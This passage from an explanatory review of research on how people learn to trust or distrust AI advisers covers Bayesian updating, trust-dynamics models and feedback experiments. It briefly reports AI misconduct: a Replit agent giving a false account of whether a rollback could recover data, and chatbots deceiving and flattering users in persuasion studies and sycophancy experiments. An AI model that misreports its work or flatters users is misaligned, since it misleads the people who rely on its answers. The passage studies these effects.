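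The chance of delegating changes much more gradually with belief than it would if one person followed a strict threshold. A 20-point fall in someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy would lower an even chance of delegating only to about 41 percent. Averaging over people with different thresholds would make the change more gradual, as would careless answers on the 100-point scales. The type of question also mattered. In a model that left out self-confidence, the odds of delegating a picture question were about three times those of delegating a grammar question at the same stated belief, perhaps because people felt surer of their own grammar.

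### Two-thirds of the reports did not move

In their August 2026 reanalysis of the same data, Biswas and colleagues looked at the individual changes behind the average slope. Participants reported exactly the same estimate as before in 67.3 percent of trials, and the change was less than five points in 76.4 percent.

The slope was 0.494 across all the changes the researchers could compare with a benchmark. It rose to 0.682 when they left out the task records best described by a model of no change, and to 0.949 when they kept only the reports that moved. Keeping only those reports selects on the reaction the researchers want to measure, so these slopes don't establish that people either ignore an outcome or update almost perfectly.

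When people round their reported beliefs, averaging only the reports that changed can mislead. Suppose Bayes' rule requires everyone to lower their estimate by 4 points, but everyone's private belief falls by 2. If beliefs are evenly spread and people report to the nearest 5, 40 of every 100 people will cross a rounding boundary and report a drop of 5, while 60 will report no change. The average reported drop across all 100 is 2 points, which matches the change in private beliefs and is half of what Bayes' rule requires. Among the 40 whose reports changed, the average drop is 5 points, so they seem to overreact by a quarter.

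In a different population, half the people might ignore the outcome and the other half might lower their estimate by the full 4 points. The average drop would again be half the required amount, and those who changed their estimate would look perfectly Bayesian. The slopes alone are not enough to distinguish these populations. They also don't imply that an interface that made everyone pay attention would raise the overall slope to 0.949, because the people it persuaded to update might do so by much less than those who already update. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge the same limit and treat the higher slope as a description of the data.

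Rounding does not explain well why some people never changed their estimates. It can hide one small change, but small changes in the same direction add up. Suppose someone starts the grammar task with an estimate of 80 percent, gives it as much weight as ten outcomes, and then sees three right answers and seven wrong ones. Her estimate should fall to 55. If she adjusted only half as much, it would still fall to about 68, which she would report as 70 if she rounded to the nearest 5.

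Some participants kept the same estimate of the AI's accuracy throughout each task. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end. The other participants' average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points, although both groups saw equally surprising outcomes. Those who never changed their estimates either didn't learn or didn't report what they had learned. Biswas and colleagues note that participants may have had too little incentive to report small changes.

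Across all participants, reported estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the participant expected. They changed on about 37 percent of the first three trials of a task and about 30 percent of later trials, a decline in the direction Bayes' rule predicts as evidence accumulates. Participants' AI literacy and general trust in automation did not reliably predict whose estimates would stay the same.

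People can also have a good reason to leave a belief unchanged. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on learning from AI recommendations, found that 78.6 percent of beliefs about the question itself did not change after a recommendation. A recommendation that matches what someone already thinks may give them no reason to change their belief. Participants' initial beliefs were right 61 percent of the time, and the AI's recommendations were right 76 percent of the time. The two would agree 56 percent of the time if they were right or wrong independently, and 85 percent of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The 78.6 percent is therefore consistent with a model in which people change their beliefs only when the AI disagrees with them.

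### Separate weights for success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fit a learning model to trust ratings instead of stated probabilities. They start from the Beta-Bernoulli model but let each person weight successes and failures differently. After a success, α rises by a weight w(s) instead of 1, and after a failure, β rises by w(f). Predicted trust is still α/(α + β). For each person, they estimate the starting values of α and β and the two weights.

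If the weights are equal, this is still Bayesian learning. Doubling both weights has the same effect on trust as halving the strength of the prior. Guo and Yang had no separate measure of prior strength, so their model cannot show whether people were conservative. What it can show is whether someone counts failures more heavily than successes, which has a lasting effect. If the system succeeds with probability r, trust eventually settles at

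r × w(s) / [r × w(s) + (1 − r) × w(f)].

With equal weights, this equals r. In one illustration, Guo and Yang give successes a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50. A user with those weights whose system is right 80 percent of the time would settle at 16/(16 + 10), or about 62 percent, and more experience would not correct the error. A conservative user with equal weights would eventually reach 80 percent.

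Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones and looked for threats in their camera images, with help from a detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang gave the model each person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that, and used it to predict the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most participants, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes.

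### Types of updater

Guo and Yang then sorted the participants by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted that trust. Most were "Bayesian decision makers," whose trust followed the drones' performance and gradually settled. "Oscillators" had trust that swung up and down in ways the model could not predict, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. The label "Bayesian" is generous, since people in that group could still weigh failures and successes unequally.

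*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found the same three groups among people working with a robot on a series of sites. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), 91 of 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators.

In that last study, the usual pattern of giving failures more weight than successes came from the 25 disbelievers. Averaged over all 130 people, the fitted weights were about 2.6 for failures and 1.6 for successes. Disbelievers averaged 6.48 for failures and 0.43 for successes. Bayesian decision makers, the largest group, gave successes slightly more weight, averaging 2.21 for successes and 1.88 for failures.

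Even the disbelievers hardly reacted to failures. Their starting values of α and β averaged 72 and 335, which means an initial trust of 18 percent and a prior that counted as much as more than 400 outcomes. One failure would lower such a person's trust by about 0.3 of a percentage point. The average failure weight can therefore be well above the average success weight mainly because of people who distrusted the system from the start and whose trust barely changed.

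These groups are convenient descriptions and may not be distinct kinds of people. A clustering method will divide any data into the number of groups requested, and "oscillator" mostly means that the model failed. Biswas and colleagues compared 13 models that could generate a whole series of estimates. Among the 656 short records they could classify, a no-change model fitted best for 35.5 percent, a model with different learning rates for good and bad news for 26.1 percent, and plain Bayesian updating for 0.9 percent. But when the researchers simulated ten-trial records from a known model, the comparison often identified the wrong one. It was right 60 percent of the time for the no-change model, 40 percent for the model with different learning rates, and less than 20 percent for several others.

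Some participants also fell into different groups on different tasks. The no-change model was the best fit for only 42 of the 240 participants in all three tasks, and for another 73 in one or two.

### Whether failures count for too much

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how much each success and failure changed trust, and whether the final result of the task also affected it. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried 40 times to say which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

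| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The aid's failures changed trust about three times as much as its successes. When the person was wrong both times, trust changed by 4.2 points after a failure and 1.6 points after a success. When the person was right both times, the changes were 3.7 and 1.2 points. Researchers often call this difference negativity bias.

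However, an unbiased learner who thinks the aid is right 75 percent of the time would also react three times as strongly to a failure as to a success. After the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups. If those ratings work like probabilities, the observed ratios are about what Bayes' rule implies. The same applies to older experiments in which failures were very rare, because an unbiased learner who has seen almost nothing but successes should lose a lot of trust after a failure. Yang and colleagues describe one by Lee and Moray (1992) in which a simulated pasteurization plant worked well except for faults on two trials, and trust fell sharply after each.

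The final trust ratings could reflect a real bias, because all three groups ended below the aid's true accuracy, which was 70, 80 or 90 percent depending on the group. If their trust had settled by then, the formula from Guo and Yang implies that they gave failures 1.4 to 2 times as much weight as successes. But people who began with low trust and were still learning would also have ended too low, and a trust rating of 57 doesn't necessarily mean that someone thought the aid had a 57 percent chance of being right.

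Whether successes or failures change people's beliefs more may depend on which are more informative. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 trials whether an AI was right, using only the confidence it displayed. The AI was right half the time in every group. Failures had more influence than successes when the AI was overconfident, but successes had more influence in another group. Participants facing the overconfident AI learned fairly quickly, improving from 55 percent correct judgments in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten. They had to make a new judgment on every trial and earned a cent for each correct one, so they had more reason to use what they had learned than people who are only asked for an updated estimate.

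Nationality may matter too. *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* (2019) fitted a trust model to two experiments with 581 and 333 people. American participants trusted the system less than Indian participants did and reacted more strongly when it missed something, so a single ratio of failure weight to success weight is unlikely to fit everyone.

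### When the mistake does damage

The last column of the table also shows outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how things turned out. In two of the rows, the participant was right at first and the aid was wrong. Trust fell by 3.7 points when participants kept the right answer and by 5.0 when they switched to a wrong one, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake. Yang and colleagues found this difference among 53 participants who had experienced both situations (p = 0.01). It was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

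Participants chose whether to follow the aid, so the two situations probably differed in other ways. People are more likely to switch to the aid's answer when they already trust it, and trust that starts higher can fall further after a failure. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the Beta-Bernoulli model, the drop is proportional to the current estimate, so a 35 percent larger drop would require 35 percent higher trust, for example 81 instead of 60. That is a large change for one person within 40 trials. A cleaner experiment would randomize whether the aid's mistake affects the final result.

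Good results did not have a matching effect. When the participant was wrong at first and the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if she followed the aid and 1.6 points if she did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust rose more after the aid corrected a mistake (1.9 points) than after it confirmed a right answer (1.2 points). Yang and colleagues treat this second difference as a bias, though it could also reflect what people inferred about how hard the pictures were.

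Outcome bias is a problem for oversight because it makes trust depend on luck and on other safeguards. A reviewer who catches an AI's error in time learns as much about its accuracy as she would if the error had reached a customer. If she lowers her trust less because she caught the error, she gives the AI some of the credit for her own vigilance. But if "trust" includes how safe it feels to depend on the AI, then harm is relevant, and the two errors need not lower the rating equally.

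### How slow learners can leave suddenly

People who update their beliefs slowly on average can still abandon an AI abruptly. The user in the earlier example is right 75 percent of the time, so she should stop delegating when one failure lowers her estimate of the AI's accuracy from 80 to 72.7 percent. If she lowers her estimate by only half as much, to 76.4 percent, she keeps delegating. A second failure lowers it to 73.3 percent, and she stops. Updating slowly delays her decision by one failure but does not make the switch more gradual.

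Participants in the forecasting experiments had also seen far more than one error before they chose. In the first admissions experiment, the model missed the target in about 12 or 13 of 15 practice forecasts. Someone who expected it to succeed 47 percent of the time, and gave that expectation as much weight as ten observed outcomes, should have lowered the estimate to about 30 percent. Half that revision would have brought it to 38 percent, close to the 37 percent that participants gave after seeing both records. Most of them then bet on their own forecasts, although on average they still rated the model higher. People can therefore revise their beliefs conservatively and still abandon the model.

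Individual changes can also be much larger than the average. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, estimates changed by an average of 4 points per trial, but only a third of them changed at all, so those that did must have changed by about 12 points on average. Someone might, for example, keep her estimate at 80 through several outcomes and then drop it to 65.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024), by Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, describes the "if it ain't broke" model of learning by Gallistel and colleagues. In this model, people keep their current estimate until they have enough evidence that it is wrong, and then may change it a lot. The paper also cites work suggesting that such jumps may come partly from the design of earlier experiments, in which leaving an answer alone took less effort than changing it. In the experiments the paper reanalyzes,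 the slider starts at 50 for each new judgment, so repeating the previous estimate takes effort too.

None of these experiments shows whether people learn more slowly about an AI than about a person. Biswas and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, and participants might have been just as conservative about a person, or more so. Their result is therefore compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' claim that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans.

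Their data could help explain why people stop delegating, because they include both the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy and her confidence in her own, which a rational user would compare. When a user stops delegating after an AI failure, her estimate of the AI may have dropped sharply or slipped just below her confidence in herself. If neither happened, a change in her beliefs about accuracy is probably not why she stopped.

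## Experiments with and without feedback on who was right

People who hear the correct answer after each conversation with a chatbot learn to follow a reliable one more than an unreliable one. Without this feedback, they follow a chatbot that has been wrong every time about as readily as one that has always been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report both results in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The second result is partly due to their choice of questions, which were so hard that participants could learn little about the chatbot's reliability from their own knowledge.

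### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, that was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie.

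The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth and last, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
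| 1: AI (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI (128) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI (106) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI (97) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint (103) | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint (114) | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI (140) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person (123) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first three experiments used students, and the fourth recruited people online. In the first two, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about, which is why so many people switched. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (about 95 percent on average). The third experiment is the best test of feedback, because the researchers decided at random who would get it. Without feedback, the difference between 48 and 38 percent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), so there is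 no reason to think a record of errors made the AI more persuasive.

### What participants learned from feedback

The adviser's last answer in the third experiment was always wrong, so the 67 percent who followed the previously reliable AI gave up a correct answer. Their reasoning may still have been sound, because feedback had shown that the AI was right both times they had disagreed with it before. Suppose someone starts with no idea who will win a disagreement, and treats this as equivalent to having seen each side win once. After two wins for the AI, she should put its chance of being right in the next disagreement at 3/4. Participants with the unreliable AI had been right in both of their disagreements, so by the same calculation they should put its chance at 1/4. People learned from feedback to rely on the better adviser, but this also made them easier to mislead when it erred.

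In the first experiment, 61 percent of participants followed an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row. This could be reasonable, depending on what they expected of the AI. Suppose a participant initially believes that the AI is right 90 percent of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten observed outcomes. Four failures lower her estimate to 9/14, or 64 percent. Her confidence in her own answer, on the researchers' scale, corresponds to about a 60 percent chance of being right, so the AI still seems slightly more reliable. But participants rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, which fits this explanation less well.

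Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, people followed the AI in 83 percent of their first disagreements with it, which left little room for a rise. But this rate comes mostly from conversations in which the AI argued for the truth. In a fairer comparison, which was not planned in advance, a perfect record raised the rate from 74 to 90 percent.

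### Why they learned so little without it

Participants without feedback had little evidence to learn from. The researchers made every adviser agree with the participant's first answer in exactly two of the first four conversations, so participants could judge an adviser only by its arguments, not by how often it agreed with them. When advisers disagreed in those early conversations of the second experiment, the reliable one persuaded participants 83 percent of the time and the unreliable one 53 percent. Participants resisted many of the false claims, but by the fifth conversation they followed both advisers equally.

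Jones and colleagues worry that people could reject an adviser's claims without becoming more sceptical of the adviser, but even a rational learner might have changed her mind only slightly. Suppose she counts every conversation that ends in agreement as a success, and the two that began in agreement also end that way. The reliable adviser then scores about 3.7 out of 4 and the unreliable one 3.1. If she initially estimated each adviser's success rate at 0.80, and gave that estimate the weight of ten outcomes, she would end at 0.83 for the reliable adviser and 0.79 for the unreliable one. An experiment with 128 people would probably miss a gap that small. Participants did say that the reliable AI was wrong less often, rating it 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the unreliable one.

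The choice of questions also limits the conclusion. In a trial run, 90 students got 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 64 percent. In the main experiments, participants were wrong 45 percent of the time even when they were at least 90 percent confident. The results therefore apply best to people who ask an AI about things they do not understand and cannot check, and much less to a nurse who asks about a drug she gives every day. The 89 percent switching rate should not be expected elsewhere, since participants earned nothing for being right and the last adviser always disagreed with them. The evidence for the effect of feedback is stronger, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups who faced the same kind of question.

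### Hints, human advisers and the truth

Some participants in the third experiment saw only a hint, which was a line stating the AI's answer with no argument. Across all groups, 17 percent switched answers after a hint and 42 percent after a conversation, although the AI's answer was wrong in both cases. The AI's record also affected how people responded to hints, and the researchers could not show that this effect was smaller than in conversations. People may simply have learned how often the AI was right, without coming to trust it more because they had talked to it.

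In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 percent of all conversations and with a human adviser in 65 percent. The researchers called both "an advisor", so this is not the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found by changing a label. The human advisers were other participants, who had to defend assigned answers that they often did not understand. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the AI.

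On the last question, people relied on the AI 35 percentage points less if it had been wrong half the time than if it had a perfect record. For human advisers, the difference was only 6 points. This resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' claim that people punish algorithms more than humans for errors, but people relied on the AI more than on the humans when both had perfect records, and no less when both had been wrong half the time. The human advisers may also have gained little from a perfect record because they explained their correct answers badly.

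The AI was only somewhat more persuasive when it was right. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations in which the AI's record didn't indicate whether its current answer was right. When it disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if its answer was true and 71 percent if it was false. The estimated gap was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50 percent confident and 17 points for those who had been 90 percent confident, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to persuade. Human advisers had more trouble persuading people of false answers. On the last question, they succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones.

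### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

When agreement does vary, people use it to judge an adviser. The clearest evidence comes from earlier work on simple classifiers, which give a yes-or-no prediction without an argument. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases. The researchers scripted the model's predictions to match the majority's answer in 40, 70 or 100 percent of these cases, while keeping its accuracy at 70 percent.

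Everyone then saw the same predictions for ten harder cases. People whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to switch to its answer, and they relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate. In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 percent of them. Reliance then depended on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect.

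How often an adviser agrees with you can be a good guide to the adviser's accuracy. In an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots and heard advice from four recorded voices, two of them right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent. People gave more weight to the more accurate voices, with no reliable difference between those who got feedback and those who did not. Their own answers were right about 71 percent of the time, so they would have agreed with a more accurate voice in about 63 percent of cases and a less accurate one in 54 percent. They also heard each voice 100 times. By contrast, Jones and colleagues' participants had four conversations to learn from and were right on only 49 percent of the original questions.

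Shared mistakes, however, can make a user rank two advisers in the wrong order. Suppose Tom answers 100 yes-or-no questions about nutrition, feels sure of every answer, and gets 55 right. He consults two AI systems:

| | Agrees where Tom is right (55) | Agrees where Tom is wrong (45) | Total agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 49.5 | 4.5 | 54% | 90% |
| Second AI | 50 | 40 | 90% | 55% |

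The first AI makes few mistakes, and they are unrelated to Tom's. The second repeats most of the myths he believes. If he judges accuracy by how often each AI agrees with him, he will wrongly rank the second above the first. A little feedback would correct this. If the first AI's errors are spread evenly over the questions, it is correct in 88 percent of the cases where the two systems disagree, so looking up five of those answers would probably be enough to show him which is more accurate.

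*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people. Some participants had to choose between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them. With feedback, they overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser. Without it, some strongly preferred the accurate adviser and others strongly preferred the one who tended to agree with them.

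Agreement may matter less when a question has no right answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people advice on everyday moral dilemmas. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often picked an AI that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose this AI 40 percent of the time, about 10 percentage points more than one that recommended the favoured option for reasons they did not share.

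### Fluency and flattery

A chatbot can also seem reliable because it explains itself well. The difference between hints and conversations suggests how much this matters, though conversations also add arguments and attention. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the AI's first message included flattery, the odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive.

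Experiments that vary an AI's manner give better evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of a sycophantic model's responses about 9 percent higher and had more confidence in its capability and reliability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain had 398 people use one of four versions of the same chatbot to discuss policy questions or get comments on their emails. A version told to put accuracy first was right 82 percent of the time on a separate test in which a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version. Participants found the more accurate version less trustworthy. But versions told to be extra agreeable did no better than the ordinary one, which already sided with users' stated opinions 72 percent of the time on one test.

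### Which everyday uses give feedback

Some uses of AI give feedback within minutes. A programmer sees whether the code runs, a traveller finds the museum open or shut, and a cook tastes the sauce. Advice about diet, investments or a career may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then other causes will have affected the result. Questions about history or a quarrel with a friend may never get a clear answer. Many tasks give feedback on only part of the AI's work. Code that runs may contain a security flaw that nobody finds for months, so the programmer can learn how often the AI writes working code without learning how often it writes safe code.

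Whether users follow the advice also affects what they find out. As Lu and Yin point out, a college that rejects an applicant never sees how that student would have done. Lemkin tried a rollback despite what the Replit agent had told him, and discovered that the agent was wrong. If he had believed it, he would have lost the data and had no reason to think the agent was wrong.

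## Experiments on what people infer from easy mistakes and hard successes

People tend to lower their opinion of an AI more when it gets an easy problem wrong than when it gets a hard one wrong, and to raise it more when it gets a hard one right. This is a sound way to judge a person, because a student who cannot add fractions is unlikely to manage calculus. But it can mislead users of AI, which can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, named this habit "human projection" and tested it with mathematics problems and a parenting chatbot. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), cited in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), reported a similar effect with older automated aids, which lost people's trust when they failed at tasks the operators found easy.

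### How difficulty changes the inference

Dreyfuss and Raux model a user who believes that an AI has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics. The user expects a more able AI to have a better chance of success on every task, and any AI to have a lower chance on harder tasks. The user also believes that an able AI's chance of success exceeds a less able AI's by the largest proportion on hard tasks, so success at a hard task is strong evidence of high ability. Failure at an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, because the user believes an able AI would hardly ever fail at one.

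The user's possible mistake is about which tasks the AI finds hard. She takes the difficulty of a task for the AI to be

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI),

where λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 1 she assumes that the AI struggles with exactly what people struggle with, and at λ = 0 human difficulty does not affect her judgment.

The first prediction is that, before seeing any results, people will expect an AI to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. The second is that a failure will lower their estimate of the AI's ability more if the task was easy for humans, and a success will raise it more if the task was hard.

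Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong AI would solve 95 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak AI would solve 75 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones. She therefore thinks the AI has a 40 percent chance of solving a hard problem. The table shows what she should believe after a single result, according to Bayes' rule.

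| Result she sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Chance it solves the next hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 17% | 27% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy problem | 56% | 42% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |

A weak AI is five times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy task (25 percent against 5), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80 against 40). Failing the easy task therefore lowers confidence in the AI by 13 points, and failing the hard one lowers it by 7. The Beta-Bernoulli model does not include difficulty, so in that model both failures would lower confidence by the same amount.

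### The mathematics test

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92 percent. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent of the problems right, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and did about equally well on easy and hard problems.

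Next, participants each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222 participants) had solved each one. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90 percent on the easiest problems to 65 percent on the hardest, although its real success rate barely changed with difficulty. Participants overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Their estimates accounted for 39 percent of the variation in human performance and 0.2 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's.

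Difficulty affected estimates about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person. This could be because participants also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics overall, and difficulty matters less to someone very able. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, difficulty affected estimates for humans almost the same amount as for ChatGPT. People may therefore have treated ChatGPT like a person who is good at mathematics, rather than only partly judging it as they would a person.

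To test the second prediction, the researchers asked for an estimate on one hard problem, revealed the result on a different problem, and asked again. Both halves of the prediction held, but unequally. Multiplying their regression estimates by the gaps in difficulty between the easy and hard problems gives these approximate effects:

| Comparison | Predicting ChatGPT | Predicting a person |
|---|---|---|
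| Extra fall after an easy failure rather than a hard one | 5 points | 11 points |
| Extra rise after a hard success rather than an easy one | 13 points | 16 points |

Easy mistakes are the part of the theory that could best explain algorithm aversion, but they had the smallest effect in this experiment. People seemed to hold them against a person more than against ChatGPT, though that difference could be chance. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people judge an easy mistake more harshly when a machine makes it.

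### A human-like assistant and a black box

Projection can also make people use an AI for everything or for nothing. Someone who projects fully and sees an AI beat people at one kind of task will conclude that it is more capable than people overall, and so better at other kinds of task too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person never settles on using the AI for just one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best. But she can settle on never using it, because she then sees no results that could correct her. Their model predicts that if the AI keeps improving, she will adopt it too late and then use it for too many kinds of task.

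They tested this with 60 problems of two kinds. People solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. For each problem, participants delegated to a random person or to the AI and learned whether their choice had succeeded. Participants then chose who would answer ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

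Some participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its example answers. Others saw the same AI described as a "black box", without human references. With Morgan, 34 percent chose the AI for everything and 55 percent made the best choice, compared with 15 percent and 73 percent with the black box.

These figures come from a second sample of only 117 people. In the first sample, of 309 people, the black box also reduced overuse of the AI, but it did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many participants had misjudged which problems people find harder, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. This misjudgment is a plausible explanation for the first result, but they arrived at it after seeing that result.

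The plain presentation also lowered people's expectations generally. Before the 60 problems, participants expected Morgan to solve 89 percent of the easy problems and the black box 75 percent. Overuse remained lower with the black box after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. But in this task, anything that made people a little more sceptical of the AI was likely to help. The AI led by 43 points on hard problems, so a sceptic would still choose it there, and would be right to avoid it on easy ones. If the AI had been slightly better than people at everything, the black box might have led participants to use it too little.

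Chance probably also explains some of the overuse. Participants gave Morgan about 14 of the 30 easy problems. In samples that small, an AI that is right 66 percent of the time will match or beat people who are right 78 percent of the time in roughly a quarter of cases. Overusing the AI also lowered scores only modestly. Over the 20 final problems, the best choice would yield an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on every problem and 10.1 for never using it. Even with Morgan, most participants divided the work, so full projection can describe only a minority of them.

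### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, which the economist Emily Oster created for parents. Dewey matches each question to existing answers that people have checked. When the match is wrong, the user gets a good answer to a different question.

Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for pairs of answers in which Dewey had misunderstood the same question in two different ways. Parents rated both answers equally useless but found one misunderstanding more reasonable. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat or on the best brand of baby food.

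The 905 participants were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones, and was randomly assigned to see either reasonable or unreasonable errors in the useless answers. After the first error, people who had seen an unreasonable one estimated Dewey's accuracy about 14 points lower than people who had seen a reasonable one. At the end, participants could take a link either to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39 percent chose Dewey, compared with 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (about 15 people) used Dewey. Because these counts are so small, the link choices are much better evidence than the later use.

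Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap between their estimates cannot reflect a real difference in accuracy. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an odd misunderstanding reveals little about Dewey, because the chatbot compares texts in a way that only partly resembles how people judge similarity. Most of its answers are useful. But a parent who has just started using a chatbot doesn't know this, and nobody has shown that chatbots that make odd errors are no worse on average than those that make reasonable ones.

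The odd errors may even be safer for oversight. A parent will notice at once that baby food has nothing to do with car seats, but she might act on a wrong answer that sounds relevant. This complicates Raux's suggestion in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that developers consider what people infer from each answer when training models, since some mistakes damage trust more than others. Fewer absurd mistakes would keep people from abandoning a good tool, but if trust then rose faster than accuracy, users would check less for the remaining errors.

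### When people could see the whole pattern

A later experiment found no clear penalty for easy mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

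People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). On a questionnaire about how much AI helps them, people who had seen the easy errors gave slightly lower ratings.

This result is compatible with the mathematics test, in which ChatGPT lost about 5 points more after an easy failure than after a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents, and the estimate from the bids is too imprecise to exclude a gap of that size. Participants also saw ten results in order of difficulty and then a summary, so they had less need to guess from a single failure. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI whose pattern of mistakes is unlike a human's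 as long as they can see the pattern, as they do with calculators.

### From one question to another

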